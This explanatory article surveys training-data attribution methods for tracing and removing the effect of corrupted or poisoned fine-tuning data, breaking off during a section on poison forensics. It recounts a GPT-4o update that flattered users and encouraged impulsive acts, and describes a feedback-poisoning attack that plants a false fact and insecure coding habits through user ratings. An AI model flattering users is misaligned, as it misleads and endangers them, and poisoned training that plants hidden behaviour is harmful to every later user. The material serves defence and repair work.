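# Training-data attribution for rolling back corrupted model updates

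## What is a corrupted model update, and what are the ways to undo it?

Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained machine-learning model. It could help repair a model after a corrupted update, which is a round of training that makes the model behave harmfully because of some of the data used. Some companies keep training their language models after release, partly on what users type and how they rate the answers, and some of that material can make the model worse. The harmful data may be poison, meaning examples that someone planted to change the model's behaviour, or ordinary data that nobody intended to cause harm.

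The safe remedy is a full revert, in which the developer restores a copy of the model from before the bad update. This also discards everything useful the model has learned since. If the developer could use attribution to identify the examples that did the damage, they might be able to remove only the effect of those examples and keep the rest. How realistic this is depends partly on how user data gets into a model and partly on what counts as removing the effect.

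### How a deployed model learns from its users

Pre-training uses a very large body of text to set a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is any later training that adjusts those weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two such stages for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, one or more reward signals score them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward signal can score almost anything, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it.

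User data can enter at either stage. A logged conversation can become an example to imitate, and a thumbs-up can become a score. A user's choice between two answers becomes a preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. The older way to use such pairs is to train a separate reward model on them and then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss:

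$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability under a reference copy, usually the model as it was before preference training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. All pairs have the same weight at the first training step, and after that the pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have more. A planted pair that contradicts the rest of the data will tend to be ranked in the wrong order and so have more weight.

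*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding model, Composer, in cycles of about five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. Cursor at first discarded every example in which Composer had issued a malformed command, so a malformed command could never earn a bad score. As a result, training pushed Composer towards malformed commands on tasks where it was likely to fail.

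Each round of training ends with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Ideally the checkpoint also includes the state of the optimizer, the procedure that uses each batch of examples to update the weights. Common optimizers keep running averages over past batches. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) points out that two copies of a model with identical weights but different averages can therefore diverge as soon as training resumes.

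*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that makes checkpoints much smaller, so storage is much less of a reason to keep only a few. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀, which full fine-tuning would change, and learns a correction BA, so that the model runs on W₀ + BA. B and A are thin matrices with few entries. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this shrank the checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Subtracting BA restores the original matrix exactly, but it also removes everything the adapter learned, because BA is a single sum over all of it. Training a separate adapter each day would not solve this, because each adapter learns its correction on top of the earlier ones. Removing one from the middle leaves the later ones fitted to a model that included it.

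### The GPT-4o revert of April 2025

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT is the best-documented full revert of a consumer chatbot. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

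OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer post on 2 May explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment. Neither post reports an experiment that retrained the model without the ratings, so the diagnosis is only informed opinion from people with access to the system.

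If the diagnosis is right, searching for bad examples is poorly suited to this case. The suspected cause was a reward signal. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer is reporting a real preference, so no single rating of that kind is corrupt. The problem was that many of the ratings favored flattery and that they had too much weight relative to everything else. If OpenAI had deleted the worst thousand ratings, the rest would presumably have pushed the model the same way. Attribution might have helped to show that the ratings as a group were responsible, but the repair would still have been to change the weighting.

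The episode also shows that an easy revert can discard useful work. OpenAI caught the problem within days and had the earlier version at hand, but reverting removed the work on memory and fresher data along with the sycophancy. Nothing in either post suggests that OpenAI tried to separate them first, and reverting immediately was surely right when ChatGPT was reaching 500 million people a week. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company says sycophancy fell by more than two-thirds in the model's successor, GPT-5.

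### What one user's ratings can do

In deliberate corruption, by contrast, individual examples do matter. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a single ordinary user, who can only write prompts and rate answers, could change a model for everyone. Because such a user cannot write the model's answers, the attacker asks the model to flip a coin and to say, on heads, that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle and, on tails, that no such species is known. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up whenever the model makes the false statement. The attack uses randomness because a rating can only raise the probability of an answer that the model gives only some of the time.

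The team simulated the feedback pipeline on two open 7-billion-weight models, training LoRA adapters with KTO, a method related to DPO that uses ratings of single responses instead of pairs. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The model picked the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker also appended the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so a routine capability check would have missed the change.

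Diluting the poisoned data with clean examples helped less than one might hope. In a version with fake financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still led the model to the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no poison. Hillel and colleagues suspect that the poisoned examples all push the weights in one direction, while the clean ones push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel them out.

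The attack was less effective, however, when the team asked open questions instead of multiple-choice ones. The model mostly answered from what it had known before, and even with 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, only 16% of open answers repeated the planted claims. Insecure code was the exception. The attacker rewarded programs that skip a standard security check on web connections, and 60% of freely written solutions then skipped it. The team thinks feedback more easily strengthens a habit the model already partly has than teaches it a new fact. The reported effects with DPO were much smaller, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers, so the paper's claim that they are comparable to the KTO results is hard to accept. All of these experiments used small models and simulated logs, without whatever filters a commercial provider applies. They show that an attacker can corrupt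 a model through feedback, and that hundreds of examples can be enough.

### A running example: 300 examples in 300,000

As a running example, suppose a company fine-tunes its chatbot once a day for 30 days, on 10,000 user examples a day, and saves a checkpoint after each update. On days 12 to 14, a few accounts slip in 300 corrupt examples, about 1% of the data from those days and close to the dilution in the fake-news experiment. The company notices the harm after the day 30 update. Its last clean checkpoint is from day 11, so a full revert discards 19 days of learning from 190,000 examples, of which only 300 were corrupt.

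Two measures from information retrieval, recall and precision, describe how well a method finds the 300 corrupt examples. Recall is the share of the corrupt examples that the method flags, and precision is the share of the flagged examples that are corrupt. If the company flags 600 examples and 240 of them are corrupt, recall is 80% and precision is 40%, and removing the flagged examples leaves 60 corrupt ones in the data and discards 360 harmless ones. The full revert amounts to flagging everything after day 11, which gives 100% recall and 0.16% precision. An alternative can therefore be imprecise and still waste less. A list of 10,000 suspects that contained all 300 would be 97% harmless examples, but it would still save 180,000 examples that the full revert discards. Missing some of the 300 is a more serious failure than flagging harmless examples.

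Sometimes the company will not need attribution. If it can tell from access logs that the attack ran from day 12 to day 14, it can drop all the data from those three days and keep the other 160,000 examples. It needs attribution when its only evidence is the harmful outputs. Those outputs form the attribution query, the behaviour that the company wants to trace to particular training examples.

### Four responses, and the model each one aims at

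The full revert has the simplest target, which is the chatbot as it stood after day 11. That version already existed, so the company doesn't have to estimate it. The only assumption is that the corruption did not start earlier than the company thinks.

Replay means restarting from the day-11 checkpoint and repeating days 12 to 30 without the suspect examples. The aim is to get the chatbot that the same 19 days would have produced if nobody had submitted those examples. More than one model fits that description because, as Abdullah X shows, the final weights also depend on the order and grouping of the remaining examples, the random seeds and the learning-rate schedule. The developer therefore has to specify which rerun counts. Replay also doesn't fully recreate a world without the attack. From day 13 onwards, users were talking to an already altered chatbot and rating its answers, and replay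 removes the 300 examples but keeps those users' reactions. It also repeats most of the 19 days' computing.

Approximate unlearning aims for the same model as replay, but without repeating the training. It adjusts the day-30 weights until the chatbot behaves as if it had never seen the suspect examples, without a guarantee of success. Much of the research grew out of privacy law, where people ask for their own records to be deleted, so the list of what to remove is complete by definition. A company dealing with poisoned data has no such list. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named this harder problem corrective unlearning, which means removing the effect of bad data when only part of it has been identified. In their formulation, the proper target is the model trained without *all* the manipulated examples, known and unknown. Retraining without the flagged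 examples, the gold standard in privacy work, therefore aims at the wrong model, because the unflagged ones still influence it in the same way. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) restates this point for newer methods, and the same problem applies equally to replay.

Patching leaves the bad data's influence in place and trains the model further until the unwanted behaviour stops. It targets the behaviour and does not try to reproduce the model that other data would have produced. A cruder patch changes only the model's instructions, as OpenAI did on that Sunday night. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that involved both training changes and added instructions. Over several generations, OpenAI's models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins. Staff noticed that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses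 but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, and then found that the reward signal for that personality tended to score creature metaphors higher. The habit had spread beyond Nerdy, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written answers as later training data. OpenAI dropped the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but did not revert the model. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in its coding tool to limit that model's goblin mentions.

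## How do attribution methods score training examples?

The most direct way to score a training example, called leave-one-out retraining, is to train the model again without it and measure how much the query changes. In the running example, scoring every training example since day 11 this way would take 190,000 retrainings. Most attribution methods instead use gradients from an existing model to try to predict the results of those retrainings. A gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which some quantity, usually the loss on an example, changes as that weight increases. The loss is low when the model gives the example's output a high probability.

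### The influence function, step by step

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Statisticians had used influence functions since the 1970s, mostly on small datasets. Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

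Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z of a model with weights θ. Training on n examples looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Now pick one training example z and give it a little extra weight, ε. The best weights become:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[ R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \right]$$

Each example starts with a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z. We calculate how fast θ̂_ε changes with ε near zero, then assume that this rate stays the same all the way to −1/n.

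At a minimum the gradient is zero, so:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

This holds for every small ε, which means that the left side cannot change as ε changes. Differentiating it with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives:

$$H \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

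H is the Hessian of R at θ̂, the matrix of R's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the gradient changes as one weight changes, so H describes the curvature of the loss.

That describes how the weights move, but the company cares about the query. Let q be the query, say a harmful answer that the chatbot gave on day 30. By the chain rule, the loss on q changes at the rate:

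$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = -\nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Multiplying by −1/n gives the predicted change in the loss on q when z is absent from the training data.

The formula has three factors. The example's gradient, ∇L(z, θ̂), represents z's push on the weights, and it tends to be large for examples that the model still gets wrong. The query's gradient, ∇L(q, θ̂), picks out the part of that push that affects the loss on q. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples. It shrinks the push in directions where many of them constrain the weights, because the curvature there is high, and enlarges it in directions where few do. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points to the removal of z.

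The sign of the score is easy to get wrong. In this convention, a negative score means that extra weight on z would lower the loss on q. If q is a correct answer to a test question, such an example is helpful. If q is a harmful answer, a low loss means that the model readily produces it, so the examples with the most negative scores are the ones to investigate. Other work, such as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applied the method to language tasks, uses the opposite sign, so a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its output. Under either convention, the company should look for the examples whose removal would make the harmful answer less likely.

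One of Koh and Liang's experiments resembles the company's problem on a small scale. They trained a simple classifier on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, but first removed most of the children from the data. Of the four children left, three had returned. The classifier then made mistakes on many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 patient features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they used one misclassified child as the query, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples.

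That classifier satisfied the assumptions behind the derivation because its loss was strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and training could reach that point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. There, the Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, which makes its inverse meaningless as a measure of resistance. The usual fix, called damping, adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With damping, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for a small image network with 2,616 weights that had not finished training.

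### Fitting a mean by hand

Even when every assumption holds, the formula is only a straight-line approximation. For example, suppose a model with one weight, θ, is trained to predict the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 with the squared loss L(z, θ) = ½(z − θ)². The best θ is the mean, which is 2. Removing the 6 lowers the mean to 1, so the true change in θ is −1.

In the influence function, the gradient of the loss on the 6 is θ − z = 2 − 6 = −4 and the Hessian is 1, so the estimate moves at a rate of −1 × (−4) = 4 as the weight on the 6 increases. Removing the 6 corresponds to setting ε = −1/5, which gives a predicted change of −0.8. This prediction has the right sign but is a fifth too small, because the formula still divides by five when only four numbers remain.

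For the values 1, 1, 1, 6 and 6, the mean is 3. Each 6 has a gradient of −3, so the formula predicts a change of −0.6 for removing either one. A group's score is usually the sum of its members' scores, which gives −1.2 for the pair. Removing both sixes actually takes the mean from 3 to 1, a change of −2, so the prediction is 40% too small.

In this model the shortfall always equals the share of the data removed, so removing one number in five gives a shortfall of 20%, and removing two in five gives 40%. A real model has many weights, and in a linear model the share that counts is the share of the examples bearing on the same weights. The shortfall for the 300 corrupt examples could therefore be much larger than 0.1%, their share of the company's 300,000 examples. If they are the only examples about a made-up animal, they are nearly all of the data bearing on that animal. Removing them all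 is then a large change, and the sum of their scores may greatly underestimate its effect. Koh and Liang acknowledged that influence functions depend on the model not changing much, and left larger changes as an open question.

The ranking can still be correct when the formula underestimates effects in this way. In both examples, it correctly gives the sixes larger effects than the ones. The order of the scores matters more than their size for finding suspects, but the size matters when the company wants to know whether removing the suspects will be enough.

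### Making the formula affordable

For a model with p weights, the Hessian has p² entries. With 7 billion weights that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers, too many to store, and inverting the table would take far more work still. Koh and Liang avoided building it. A computer can multiply the Hessian by a given vector at roughly the cost of computing a gradient, without ever writing the Hessian down, and by repeating such products it can approximate the inverse Hessian times the query's gradient. That result is a single vector. The computer calculates it once per query and then takes its dot product with each training example's gradient. (The dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.)

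The repeated products are slow on large models, so later methods simplify the curvature. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, treats each layer separately, ignoring interactions between weights in different layers. It replaces each layer's block of the Hessian with a product of two small tables, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, and so 16 million weights, the full block would have 256 trillion entries, while the two small tables have 32 million together. EK-FAC also uses the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which omits the curvature that arises because the network's outputs are nonlinear in its weights. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that this omission has the advantage of ensuring that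 the remaining curvature is never negative for the usual loss functions. Other methods reuse EK-FAC scores. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), for instance, measures how much each score changes when the query is altered.

The size of the gradients is another difficulty. In a model with 7 billion weights, one example's gradient takes up 28 gigabytes at the usual precision, and the gradients for 190,000 examples would fill more than 5,000 terabytes. TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses each gradient to a much shorter list by multiplying it by a random table of numbers. With 4,096 numbers per list, all 190,000 lists fit in about 3 gigabytes. This compression roughly preserves the dot products the formula needs, but it loses fine detail. To reduce the noise, TRAK averages its scores over several checkpoints or trained models. The developer can keep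 the compressed gradients and reuse them for later queries, whereas a method based on EK-FAC has to compute the training gradients again.

TracIn, from Pruthi and colleagues in 2020, does without the Hessian. It follows the training run and adds up what each example contributed at the steps where the optimizer used it. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, set out the reasoning. Suppose f(θ) is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on the harmful answer. If training uses plain gradient descent, step j moves the weights against the gradients of the examples in that step's batch, scaled by the learning rate η_j. To a first approximation, the drop in f during the step is the sum, over the batch, of the dot products between the gradient of f and each example's gradient. The total for one example is:

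$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{j:\, z \in \mathcal{B}_j} \eta_j\, \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_j)$$

The sum runs over the steps j whose batch 𝓑_j contained z. In practice, developers evaluate it at a few saved checkpoints instead of at every step. When f is the loss on the harmful answer, examples with large positive scores are suspects. The scores of all examples add up to roughly the total drop in f over the run, so TracIn divides that drop among the examples. It does not estimate what would have happened without z, because it ignores how later steps changed z's effect. If training on day 20 undid most of what an example did on day 12, the example keeps its full score.

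The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, while language-model developers mostly use Adam. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient. If a weight's gradients are always large, an example with a large gradient on that weight may therefore move it very little. Xia, Malladi and colleagues published LESS in 2024 as a way to choose fine-tuning data. It corrects for this scaling by replacing the example's raw gradient with the update Adam would make from it. Like TracIn, LESS leaves out the curvature and the later steps. It also leaves out the example's effect on the running averages, which changes how Adam treats later examples.

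### A model trained in rounds

The derivation began with weights that minimise the average loss over all the training data. The company's chatbot does not have such weights, because it learned from each day's data in turn, and each round may have undone part of the last. Bae and colleagues describe the two-stage version of this problem. If a model trains on one dataset and then on another, the influence function can only treat them as a single dataset on which the final weights are optimal. The weights usually aren't optimal on the earlier dataset, because networks forget. The formula also doesn't account for when the model trained on each example, so two identical examples, one from day 12 and one from day 29, receive identical scores.

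The alternative is to differentiate through the training run itself, step by step, which researchers call unrolling. Suppose z appears in the batch at step k. The update at that step pushes the weights by an amount proportional to z's gradient, and every later step then transforms the push. At step j, plain gradient descent multiplies any small difference in the weights by I − η_j H_j, where I is the identity (which leaves a vector unchanged) and H_j is the curvature on that step's batch. The effect of z's weight on the weights at the final step T is then:

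$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon} = -\sum_{k:\, z \in \mathcal{B}_k} \frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\, \nabla L(z, \theta_k)$$

B is the number of examples in a batch. TracIn in effect keeps the gradient at the end of this expression and drops the bracketed terms.

The brackets determine how much of an example's effect survives later training. With a single weight, batches of one and a learning rate of 0.1, an example with a gradient of −4 pushes the weight up by 0.4. If the later examples have a curvature of 1, each later step multiplies the push by 0.9, and after 20 steps only about 0.05 of it is left. If the curvature is 0.01, each step multiplies it by 0.999 and nearly all of the 0.4 survives. Later training therefore removes what an example taught quickly only if the later data also bear on it. More training may not remove poison, because sixteen days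 of ordinary conversations after day 14 may contain nothing about a made-up animal.

Exact unrolling requires every intermediate state of the model. As of 2024, the largest model on which Bae and colleagues knew of anyone doing it had 300,000 weights. Their own method, SOURCE, approximates the calculation with a handful of checkpoints, six in their experiments. It divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient and the average curvature as constant within each one. For a run with two segments and an example z from the first, the effect on the final weights is:

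$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon} \approx -\frac{1}{N_1}\; e^{-\bar\eta_2 K_2 \bar H_2}\,\left(I - e^{-\bar\eta_1 K_1 \bar H_1}\right)\bar H_1^{-1}\, \bar g_1$$

N₁ is the number of examples in the first segment's data, K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of steps in the two segments, and bars mark averages over a segment. The vector ḡ₁ is the average gradient of z during the first segment. The bracket, the inverse curvature and ḡ₁ together give the displacement that z has caused by the end of the first segment. The exponential to their left is the fraction of that displacement that remains after the second segment. In the company's case, the first segment could be days 12 to 14 and the second days 15 to 30, with the daily checkpoints supplying the averages. SOURCE would need the suspects' gradients only at the checkpoints for days 12 to 14, but it would need the curvature for both segments.

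With only one segment, the expression behaves much like the influence function with damping λ = 1/(learning rate × number of steps). This gives damping a meaning it had lacked, because the constant now represents incomplete training in directions of low curvature, where a short run barely moves the weights. SOURCE takes about C times as much compute as an EK-FAC influence function, where C is the number of checkpoints. Unlike exact unrolling, it ignores the order of examples within a segment and correlations between steps, and it estimates the average effect over many possible runs instead of the effect in the actual run.

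Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, returned to exact calculation. They regard the trained model's output as one long function of the weights attached to the training examples, with everything else held fixed: the starting weights, the order of the data and every random choice. The influence function is then the gradient of that function, and they compute it by working backwards through the run:

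1. Start from the finished model and compute how the query's value depends on the final state, which includes the weights and Adam's running averages.
2. Go back one step, and load the model's state and the batch of examples from that moment.
3. Compute how much each example in the batch affected the query through this step, and add that to the example's score.
4. Compute how the query depends on the state before the step, and repeat from step 2 until reaching the start.

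The algorithm that does this is called REPLAY and is unrelated to replay as a way of repairing a model. It stores a few states and recomputes the rest, so its memory use grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

MAGIC makes none of the simplifications of EK-FAC, TRAK or SOURCE, but it is still a straight-line approximation. For the average of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, even an exact derivative estimates that removing the 6 changes the result by −0.8, when the true change is −1. MAGIC also requires a smooth training process, in which a small change in an example's weight produces a small, steady change in the result. Many standard training procedures are not smooth at first. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred initial steps of ordinary training were enough to fix this, as long as nobody needs scores for the data used in those steps. That suits a company with a clean checkpoint from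 day 11, since it only wants to score what came afterwards. The company would also need a record of the exact data order and random choices since then.

### When the model writes its own training data

All of these methods treat the training data as fixed. In online reinforcement learning, as in Cursor's five-hour cycles, the model generates the data, so each update changes the data that comes next. A bad record from day 12 can harm the model directly through the update, and indirectly by changing what the model writes on day 13. The indirect effect depends on random sampling of answers, which gradients don't pass through.

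Hu and colleagues deal with this by applying a version of TracIn to the steps of one round at a time. The data are fixed within a round because the model writes its answers before the update begins. The quantity f can be the log-probability of a particular action, which would suit a company tracing a specific harmful answer. It can also be a stand-in for overall performance that rises when the model makes better-than-expected actions more likely.

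In games and simulated control tasks, removing the records with negative scores from a single round and repeating that round's update usually improved the model. The worst records tended to be ones where the algorithm had credited a poor action or blamed a good one. The same filtering was then applied to every round. Removing all the negatively scored records was often worse than removing only some, probably because the records' effects do not simply add up.

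Hu and colleagues also tested the method on a language model with 2.7 billion weights that was being trained to write less toxic text. Filtering removed about half of the records in each round, and the model needed fewer than half as many rounds to beat standard training. Total running time fell by about a factor of four. This is good evidence that the scores can identify unhelpful records during a round, but weaker evidence for repair after the fact, because the company discovers the harm 16 days after the attack ended and scores from a single round do not extend that far. They also say that the scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning.

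*RL-IF* (2026) defines the target as leave-one-out retraining over several rounds. It splits a record's influence into an optimization effect, which acts through the weight updates, and a sampling effect, which acts through the data that the changed model then generates. The sampling effect resembles the users' reactions to the altered chatbot, and a replay leaves those reactions in the data.

### Comparing activations instead of gradients

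Another family of methods takes less compute and does not use gradients. As a language model processes text, each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations. Texts that the model processes similarly tend to have activations that point in similar directions. A developer can run the harmful answer and each training example through the model, then rank the examples by how closely the direction of their activations at some layer matches that of the answer's.

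A more targeted version averages the model's activations over a set of harmful answers and subtracts the average over a set of normal ones. The result is a direction that roughly represents the harmful behaviour, and each training example's score is how far its activations extend along that direction. Probing vectors and Concept Influence both build on directions of this kind.

These methods need only a forward pass per example, which takes less computation than the backward pass also needed for a gradient, and the developer can store the activations and search them quickly. However, similarity does not establish cause. Bae and colleagues note that such methods have no connection to what would happen if the example were absent, and that plain similarity cannot identify examples that made the behaviour less likely. A training example in which the chatbot politely refuses a harmful request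 may have activations close to those of a harmful answer because both are about the same subject, and removing it would make harmful answers more likely. Subtracting the normal answers should reduce this problem, particularly if they cover the same subjects, but the result still measures only similarity.

### Checking the scores

Many attribution methods are approximations, and the only firm way to test them is counterfactual retraining, in which the developer removes the top-ranked examples, trains again and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Bae and colleagues use a version of this test for classifiers. They take 100 correctly classified test examples. For each one, they remove the training examples that most supported the model's answer, retrain, and check whether the new model misclassifies it.

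The most common summary figure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data to remove, all of the same size, such as 1% of the examples.
2. For each subset, predict the change in the query by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
3. Retrain the model without each subset and measure the actual change.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, and average it over the queries.

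An LDS of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Because only the order counts, a method can score 1 and still be wrong about the size of every effect. In the mean-fitting example, the influence function would score 1 for subsets of any size while underestimating every change.

Ilyas and Engstrom report an LDS of 0.96 for MAGIC on a small image classifier with 1% of the data removed, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier method. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, with LoRA on instruction data. There, MAGIC reached 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while EK-FAC's and TRAK's were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, as expected of a linear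 approximation.

The comparison is somewhat harsh on the older methods, because they were designed to predict the average result over many training runs, and this test uses one specific run. MAGIC's result has held up in a second paper, also co-written by Ilyas. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.91 on image classification and 0.995 on fine-tuning a small language model, both with 1% of the training examples removed. With 5% removed, the image figure fell to 0.78 and the language figure did not fall.

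MAGIC has been less accurate over longer runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and applied MAGIC to a full run of 30,518 steps. The values in the backward calculation grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step until 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Capping this growth made the scores finite, but they were inaccurate, with an LDS of about 0.2. MAGIC did work over four windows of 100 steps, each starting from a saved checkpoint of a model with 152 million weights. The typical LDS there was between 0.86 and 0.99. In a smaller model, the LDS fell to about zero when they extended the window to 400 steps, but they also changed the batch size, so the extra length may not be the only cause.

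If the company uses batches of 64, the 19 days since its clean checkpoint amount to nearly 3,000 steps. That is well beyond the windows that worked, but the comparison is rough because fine-tuning changes a model more gently than training from scratch. The successful tests on fine-tuning suggest that longer windows may work there, but the company would have to test this itself.

Lee and colleagues also compared rankings of the same blocks of text between runs that differed in random seed, batch size or optimizer. The correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09, so a ranking that was accurate for one run was useless for another. This matters for repair because a replay that shuffles the remaining examples into new batches is a different run from the one that was scored. Patterns across whole categories did carry over. For instance, worked arithmetic examples were consistently over-represented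 among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the team continued training from a checkpoint without any worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same number of blocks at random. A company might therefore do better to add up scores by account, source or day than to rely on the rank of each example.

A method with a high LDS may also mispredict the effect of a repair. The test uses random subsets, so each contains a mixture of examples whose effects are mostly small. A repair removes the examples with the most extreme scores, whose effects all go in the same direction, and a linear approximation is least reliable in that case. In the mean-fitting example, a method with a perfect LDS could still predict only 60% of the effect of removing both sixes.

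Scoring all the training data against one query with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. For the image classifier, that was 15 minutes on one high-end chip, while EK-FAC and TRAK were 20 to 100 times slower than training. But MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while the computation for EK-FAC and TRAK hardly changes. Chen and colleagues tried to score 500 queries separately with only 50 backward passes through training. On the language model, their best method reached an LDS of 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.55 with 100, compared with 0.995 for one pass per query.

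The company can avoid most of this computation by using the average loss over all the harmful answers as one query, since Chen and colleagues note that a single backward pass can handle any weighted sum of queries. Validating the scores takes more computation. Chen and colleagues retrained 300 models for each removal size to compute their LDS figures, which is feasible for a language model with 92 million weights. With a large chatbot, a company would more likely retrain once from the day-11 checkpoint without the flagged examples, which is the same computation as the replay it was originally considering.

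## Can attribution find deliberately planted examples, and how many must it find?

Planted examples are the easiest test of attribution, because researchers who poison a dataset know which examples are bad and can calculate recall and precision. Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. A typical experiment uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. The harmful behaviour is a wrong label rather than a harmful answer. Success in these experiments is weak evidence that the same method would work on a chatbot, but they are more informative about how many poisons a repair can miss and still work.

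### Discarding the innocent examples

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) start from a single misclassified input and find the poisoned training examples by elimination. A poisoning attack usually depends on many examples that each contribute little, so they chose not to score examples one at a time. When they tried an ordinary influence function on a poisoned CIFAR-10 model, its precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, the influence function had not finished running after 15 days on four GPUs.

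Their method repeats two steps:

1. Split the remaining training examples into two clusters, according to how each example affects the model. To measure this, take an example, replace its label with equal probabilities for every class, and compute the gradient for the weights in the final layer.
2. Make a copy of the model forget one of the clusters, by training it to give equal probabilities on that cluster and the usual labels on all the other training data. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, discard the cluster as innocent.

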